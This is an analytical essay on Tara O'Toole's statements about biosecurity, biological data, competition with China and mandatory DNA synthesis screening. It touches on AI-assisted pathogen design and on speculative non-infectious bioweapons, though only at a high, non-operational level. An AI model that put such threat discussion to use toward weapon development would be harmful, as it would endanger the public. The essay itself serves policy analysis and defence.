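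Her 2023 paper makes the same point more generally, without the examples about sleep and anxiety. It says an attacker could disrupt biological function in people, plants or animals in many ways besides infection. The purposes it lists include assassination, sabotage of key industries and warnings during a crisis. These are mostly things a government or its agents would do, whereas her Senate testimony had stressed that many more actors would become able to make pathogens.

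The basic idea is sound. Poisons from living things do harm without infecting anyone, and the Biological Weapons Convention covers them for that reason. A weapon that altered the mood or wakefulness of a whole crowd is far more speculative, and O'Toole offered no evidence that anyone was close to one. Such a weapon would not spread from person to person, so the attacker would have to get a suitable dose to every victim. In 2002 Russian forces pumped a sedative gas into a Moscow theater where gunmen were holding hundreds of hostages, and the gas killed more than 100 of them. The gas was a chemical, but a biological agent meant only to put people to sleep would pose the same dosage problem.

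O'Toole does not mention AI in any of these remarks, though the National Academies' later findings about AI and toxins make the connection easy to draw. Her favored defense, a vaccine designed after an outbreak begins, would work poorly against these weapons. It can slow a disease that spreads for months, but it would come too late for people harmed in a single afternoon.

The biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange, whom Wiblin quotes, worries that AI could help build something worse than any natural pathogen. He compares biology with materials science, where engineers have made things much stronger than anything found in nature. The analogy is imperfect because engineers can test a new material as often as they like, but nobody can repeatedly test how a new disease would spread through a population. It is still a fair reply to the assumption that evolution has already produced the worst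 possible pathogen.

Dan Geer, a colleague of O'Toole's at In-Q-Tel (IQT), was more worried about timing. *National Innovation Policy*, a list of IQT's publications, summarizes a 2021 article in which he argued that progress in AI and in synthetic biology is self-reinforcing. He thought this would lengthen the wait between a new means of attack and an adequate defense. O'Toole hoped that falling costs would let defenders respond faster. Who is right depends on the threat, and the vaccines of 2020 are the best evidence for O'Toole's view.

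### Competing with China while sharing science

O'Toole described a "war for talent" with China, which was bringing home students trained in the United States and offering senior American scientists large sums for risky research. She wanted the United States to get tough on Chinese investment, and she supported reviews by CFIUS, the government committee that screens foreign investments in American companies for security risks. But she warned against killing "the goose that's laying the golden eggs". A start-up running out of cash may not survive a long review, or may lose an investor who doesn't want to wait.

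She was firmer about basic science. She said that biomedicine depends on international collaboration and the open sharing of ideas, and that a COVID-19 vaccine had to be for the world. She thought the country could preserve this openness while being "steely-eyed" about how differently the Chinese government understood power.

Three weeks later, on May 7, O'Toole and Jennifer Bouey of the RAND Corporation, a research organization, testified to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. The hearing produced evidence for both halves of this position. Bouey described a partnership on influenza that American and Chinese health agencies began in 2004. China's flu network grew to 408 laboratories and 554 hospitals, and it tests more than 20,000 flu viruses a year, which helps the World Health Organization choose the strains for each season's vaccine. Bouey wanted the United States to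 restore this kind of cooperation.

Yet the same testimony shows how easily politics can undermine the benefits of scientific partnerships. These partnerships had helped China build good laboratories, but local officials still did not report cases honestly. When Wuhan's government first announced a cluster of pneumonia cases on December 31, 2019, it reported 27. A later study by China's disease control agency found 104 cases that month, including 15 deaths.

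O'Toole was talking about openness between countries. She did not say whether scientists should publish findings that could help someone make a weapon, although her warnings about dual use raise the question. Some AI developers have since had to answer it. Evo 2's developers released the model for anyone to use, but left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data.

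## The 2023 paper and the 2024 House testimony: data, competition with China, and the question of screening

Between February 2023 and March 2024, O'Toole published *The Biorevolution*, wrote the op-ed with Sarah Sewall (which IQT dates to November 2023), and testified to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. All three were mostly about the bioeconomy, and she brought up AI chiefly as a reason to collect biological data.

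The chairman ended the House hearing by asking each witness what they would do with a magic wand. O'Toole answered, "Data is the oil of the biotechnology industry" (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Growing Stakes*, transcript, 2024). She wanted the United States to build big databases that were secure but open to American companies and researchers.

### China's clusters and America's scattered data

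O'Toole told the committee that China had set up 17 "biomedical industrial clusters", which place life-science universities alongside companies working on AI. Her source was a 2022 report by Puglisi and Chow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. She added that the party had directed China's biggest internet companies to help apply machine learning to huge collections of genomes and patient records.

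The number of clusters shows China's goals but not its results. For results, O'Toole cited an Australian Strategic Policy Institute ranking that put China well ahead in synthetic biology and biomanufacturing, and the United States ahead in medical countermeasures. The institute counted top research papers, which is a reasonable way to compare universities but a poor way to compare industries. Jason Kelly of Ginkgo Bioworks, who testified beside her, said that China's share of the world's production of biologics (drugs made by living cells) rose from 7 to 15 percent between 2018 and 2022, while North America's fell from 35 to 30 percent.

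Representative Ritchie Torres asked how China could threaten American drug companies when it had failed to develop an effective COVID-19 vaccine. O'Toole replied that China's industry was nowhere near America's but that its progress over ten years had been astounding. Chinese companies did make billions of doses of COVID-19 vaccines using older methods, but those vaccines protected people less well than the messenger-RNA vaccines. Large Western drug companies now license many experimental drugs from China, which supports her view of the industry's progress.

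She blamed ownership more than privacy for the scattered state of American data. Health systems believe they own their patients' records and hope to profit from them, so they don't want to share them. She wanted the government to sponsor several ways of sharing data and find out which worked in which situation.

Kelly explained that AI had early success with proteins because a public database, the Protein Data Bank, already held the shapes of a great many of them. Drug companies, by contrast, keep the safety data on their failed drugs to themselves. If they pooled it, Kelly said, a model might learn to predict whether a new drug was safe before anyone tested it on people.

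The example supports O'Toole's case for public databases, but it also shows that a database's size isn't enough. The Protein Data Bank was so useful because scientists had spent decades working out each structure in the laboratory. Genomes are also of limited use without the metadata O'Toole described in her 2023 paper.

### Biofoundries and patient money

O'Toole wanted a network of regional biofoundries, which are shared, largely automated laboratories where companies and universities can design, build and test engineered organisms. She also asked for public investment in computing and data standards, and for one or two large sequencing projects. One would cover all 462 known mammals of North America, and another would cover food crops, since scientists had sequenced only about 10 percent of the nearly 700 that people have historically grown. At the hearing she said it didn't matter much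 which species came first, because the project was partly meant to attract young people to the field.

She argued that private investors would not pay for this. By her figures, venture capital for biotechnology peaked at about $28 billion in 2021 and fell for the next two years, and about 85 percent of it went to medicine. Start-ups that make general-purpose tools or non-medical products have trouble raising money. Some have turned to foreign state funds, including Saudi Arabia's, which gain access to the technology without paying for the research behind it. O'Toole thought only governments could supply "patient capital", funding for work whose return is uncertain and may take a long time.

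In-Q-Tel's companies would benefit from such spending, but the argument is sound for databases and standards. These help a whole industry, including a company's competitors, so no single investor has much reason to pay for them. The argument is less convincing for biofoundries, which can charge their users.

Her evidence for the return on public money was weaker. She cited a Battelle Memorial Institute estimate that the Human Genome Project had an economic impact of $796 billion. That figure includes the activity of a whole industry, much of which would probably have grown up anyway, if more slowly, since the company Celera was sequencing the human genome at the same time.

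Biofoundries also carry a risk that O'Toole did not discuss. Automated laboratories are among the developments that would make the National Academies committee more concerned about AI. A shared public facility may still be the safest way to automate, because its staff can see what each customer is making.

### The trillion-dollar forecasts

In *The Biorevolution*, O'Toole illustrated what was at stake with a 2020 estimate from the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, of $2 trillion to $4 trillion in direct economic potential between 2030 and 2040, depending on the pace of innovation. In her House testimony she gave only the higher figure, as $4 trillion a year "over the next 10-20 years". That phrase was McKinsey's, and repeating it four years later shifted the period to 2034–2044.

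She also repeated McKinsey's finding that biology could produce 60 percent of the physical inputs to the world economy. About a third of those inputs are already biological, such as timber and farm animals. Engineered organisms could in principle make the rest, though not necessarily at a competitive price.

Another forecast that O'Toole cited has already failed. It came from a June 2023 analysis by the investment bank TD Cowen, which she summarized as predicting that synthetic biology would be a "mid-single digit trillion dollar market by 2025". The entire global bioeconomy was worth about $4 trillion a year in 2025, according to the Council on Competitiveness' *Building the World's Pre-Eminent Bioeconomy* (2025), and synthetic biology is only a small part of it. Market research firms usually value synthetic biology in the tens of billions of dollars, so the forecast was too high by a factor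 of roughly a hundred. The claim was already implausible in March 2024, when the market had less than two years to reach trillions of dollars. Perhaps the year was a mistake, or the bank was counting every product that synthetic biology might affect.

Economists do not agree on what the bioeconomy includes. The 2023 paper cites one estimate that it makes up 5 percent of American output and another, based on a different definition, that it makes up 10 percent of Europe's. O'Toole acknowledged the disagreement in the paper but left it out of her House testimony. Her advice on databases would make sense even if the bioeconomy were a tenth of the size, but the numbers made the matter seem more urgent than the evidence justified.

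### The commission's plan and what Congress has done

In *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource*, part of its April 2025 final report, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) asks Congress to have the Energy Department build a "Web of Biological Data". This would give researchers a single entry point to many collections, all in compatible formats and with built-in access controls. It would start with data from federally funded work. O'Toole had asked for much the same thing, but the commission specified who should build it and which data to start with.

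The commission also proposed a Sequencing Public Lands Initiative, which Hujber describes as a way to collect data on animals, plants, microbes and fungi. Its resemblance to O'Toole's mammal project may stem from the hearing. When O'Toole described her idea there, Kelly, who was also the commission's chairman, said that he would like to see a "national parks genome project". The agreement between O'Toole and NSCEB therefore reflects a small circle of people who talk to one another, and it is weak evidence that outsiders would reach the same conclusions.

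They differed somewhat over restrictions. NSCEB (2026), the current edition of the full report, devotes a section to blocking China from obtaining sensitive American biological data. O'Toole accepted that it might be necessary to keep some Chinese companies and researchers out, but told the House that bans alone would not secure the American bioeconomy. *It's time to get real about U.S. biocompetitiveness*, published in the trade publication BioCentury, draws the same lesson from the hearing, arguing that the United States will do better by increasing its own capacity than by tearing down other countries'.

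Congress has found restrictions easier to agree on. In December 2025 it passed an annual defense bill that included a version of the BIOSECURE Act, which limits federal business with certain foreign biotechnology companies. On August 6, 2026, Senators Pete Ricketts and Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill on biotechnology investment intended to stop the industry from moving to China (Bergeson, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Prevent “Offshoring Biotech Industry to Communist China”*).

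O'Toole also told the House that the country needed cybersecurity for data that few people had considered a national security asset. In September 2026, members of both parties proposed that the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, strengthen protection for biotechnology companies and genomic data. Starks (2026), in *House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA to step up*, notes that biotechnology still has no critical infrastructure designation of its own.

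The White House has done more than Congress to bring data together. President Trump's Genesis Mission, an executive order of November 24, 2025, aims to combine federal scientific data and supercomputers in one AI platform (Crossan and Franco, 2025, *Genesis Mission Seeks to Bolster Scientific Discovery, National Security, Energy Dominance*). But the order covers science in general and does not solve the problem O'Toole described, that hospitals and companies keep their data to themselves. Holko, Wilbanks and Howell (2026), in *AI-Ready Biodata Is America’s Next Strategic Infrastructure*, still found American biological data fragmented, short of money and poorly secured. Just Security, an online forum on law and policy, also reports that the country has no unified federal strategy.

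When O'Toole called for secure data, she mostly meant data safe from theft. Judd (2026), in a memo on biological data, also warns that someone with legitimate access might misuse the data, and proposes "managed access", which would keep most data open and put safeguards on the risky part. The distinction matters for AI because data linking a pathogen's sequence to its behavior are scarce, and a database that filled this gap would help vaccine designers but might also help an attacker. Mammal and crop genomes pose little danger of this kind, but O'Toole asked for databases with "all kinds of data".

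### What O'Toole said about rules

Her statements on governance are short and general. In passages of the 2023 paper quoted by The Sociable, she wrote that it would be essential to analyze risks and benefits openly and that "the public must actively participate". She warned that ignoring ethical concerns, or failing to guard against accidents, could endanger the whole biotechnology enterprise. In the op-ed, Sewall and O'Toole called for "legal, ethical, and security frameworks" to guide the new technologies, but did not describe those frameworks.

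She was a little more specific at the House hearing, where Torres suggested that society should allow gene editing to prevent disease but prohibit it for producing "designer babies". O'Toole thought that line would be very hard to draw. She said the country could draw some bright lines at once, but didn't name them, and proposed bringing together a group that included ordinary citizens to work through particular cases. She complained that people always raise the ethics of biotechnology and then do nothing because it's hard.

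Torres then asked about AI, imagining a world in which anyone, anywhere, could make a "perfect pathogen" that was both highly lethal and highly transmissible. O'Toole replied that she did not consider this "a credible near-term nightmare". She was increasingly worried that doomsday fears about AI and biotechnology would get in the way of using these technologies productively. She said the country needed biosecurity but should concentrate on what it could do today.

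This sounds very different from O'Toole's (2019) statement to senators that new technologies had created "a more dangerous and dynamic biothreat landscape". The two statements are compatible, because many more people could become able to make new pathogens even if nobody could make the one Torres described. She was probably right about the near term, since predicting how a new pathogen would spread among people remains very difficult. But she gave the committee no reasons. It was Kelly who said that AI was helping to make the technology available to more people, and that the American and Chinese governments both had an interest in keeping other groups from making biological weapons.

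In her written testimony and answers, O'Toole did not mention synthesis screening (the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders and customers) or propose any rules for AI models. Policymakers were debating both at the time. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, called for a federal screening framework, and the White House published one the month after the hearing. In-Q-Tel held a roundtable on the order in February 2024, and its summary reported concerns that the rules could slow AI innovation and burden smaller companies most. The summary is not evidence of O'Toole's own view, and her silence does not show that she opposed screening or AI rules, because the hearing was about China and the economy and no member asked her about screening.

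### How screening works

A supplier that screens orders uses software to compare the requested DNA sequence with a database of sequences from known pathogens and toxins. An expert usually reviews any match, because harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones and vaccine researchers have good reasons to order some dangerous sequences. The supplier also verifies who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA. It can then fill the order, ask for more information or refuse. Research published in 2025 found gaps in this screening, which suppliers then worked to close.

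Screening is attractive as a response to AI because someone has to turn a computer design into DNA before it can infect anyone, and the check applies whichever tool produced the design. Rules for AI models would intervene earlier, by limiting what developers train them on or who may use them. Such rules can prevent dangerous designs from being created, but they are hard to enforce once a developer has released a model for anyone to copy. They can also hamper vaccine designers who need the same model abilities.

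American suppliers screened voluntarily for years. On November 5, 2026, the government issued a policy that makes screening a condition of federal funding. Federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers that check both customers and orders, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in the journal Science. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, ending in October 2027. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is in charge.

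Experts quoted by 王 cautiously welcomed the policy. Drew Endy of Stanford called the change from voluntary screening to verified screening real progress, but pointed out that NIST had a lot to do in a short time and might not get the money. Kevin Esvelt of MIT said that the policy would make it harder to misuse DNA. It covers only researchers with federal funding, but he hoped it would lead companies to screen every customer. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's commentary *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, Congress would have to pass a law to cover everyone else, and the text for one already exists.

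### Should screening be mandatory?

Voluntary screening puts careful companies at a disadvantage, because they pay for the software and experts and may lose impatient customers to competitors that skip the checks. It also leaves the public only as safe as the least careful supplier. A legal requirement would spread the cost across the industry, which helps explain why many suppliers favor one. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, counts industry support among the reasons screening has advanced under administrations of both parties. Hopkins also suggests that American rules could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to follow them.

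Rob Carlson, a physicist who has tracked the cost of reading and writing DNA for more than twenty years, has long objected to restrictions on synthesis. He argues that they create insecurity because people who want DNA will find other ways to get it, as drinkers did with alcohol under Prohibition, and the government will know less about what they are making. Restrictions can also slow down the researchers a country relies on in an epidemic.

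This is a strong argument against bans and burdensome licenses, but a much weaker one against a quick check that almost every customer passes, because few people would turn to a black market to avoid one. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, take account of this danger in their goals for 2030. They want more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, but they also want DNA to remain cheap and easy for legitimate customers to buy. Carlson's point will become stronger if DNA synthesis moves from central factories into ordinary laboratories, where it is harder to supervise. The new American policy covers benchtop machines to prepare for this.

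O'Toole's premises favor mandatory screening, as long as it is fast and cheap, though this is an inference rather than a position she has stated. If many more people will be able to make new pathogens, and no enforceable treaty prevents it, a check at the point where a design is made into DNA is valuable. Her 2023 warning that an accident could endanger the whole biotechnology enterprise also supports screening, since one attack using purchased DNA could harm the industry more than years of screening costs.

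Her other premises support keeping the checks light. She thinks these technologies will spread whatever governments do, and that delays can put a start-up out of business. She also wants the United States to get better at writing DNA to keep up with China, as ExecutiveBiz's *In-Q-Tel’s Tara O’Toole* reported from a CSIS webinar. She would probably agree with Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, who told Science that screening was necessary but only one of many tools, and that vaccines and hospital preparedness deserved more money.

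O'Toole's likely view of rules for AI models is harder to infer. Her fear that doomsday talk will hold back useful work suggests she would resist broad limits on biological design tools. Safeguards on the riskiest pathogen data would fit her views better, because she wants the government to organize the databases and set their standards.
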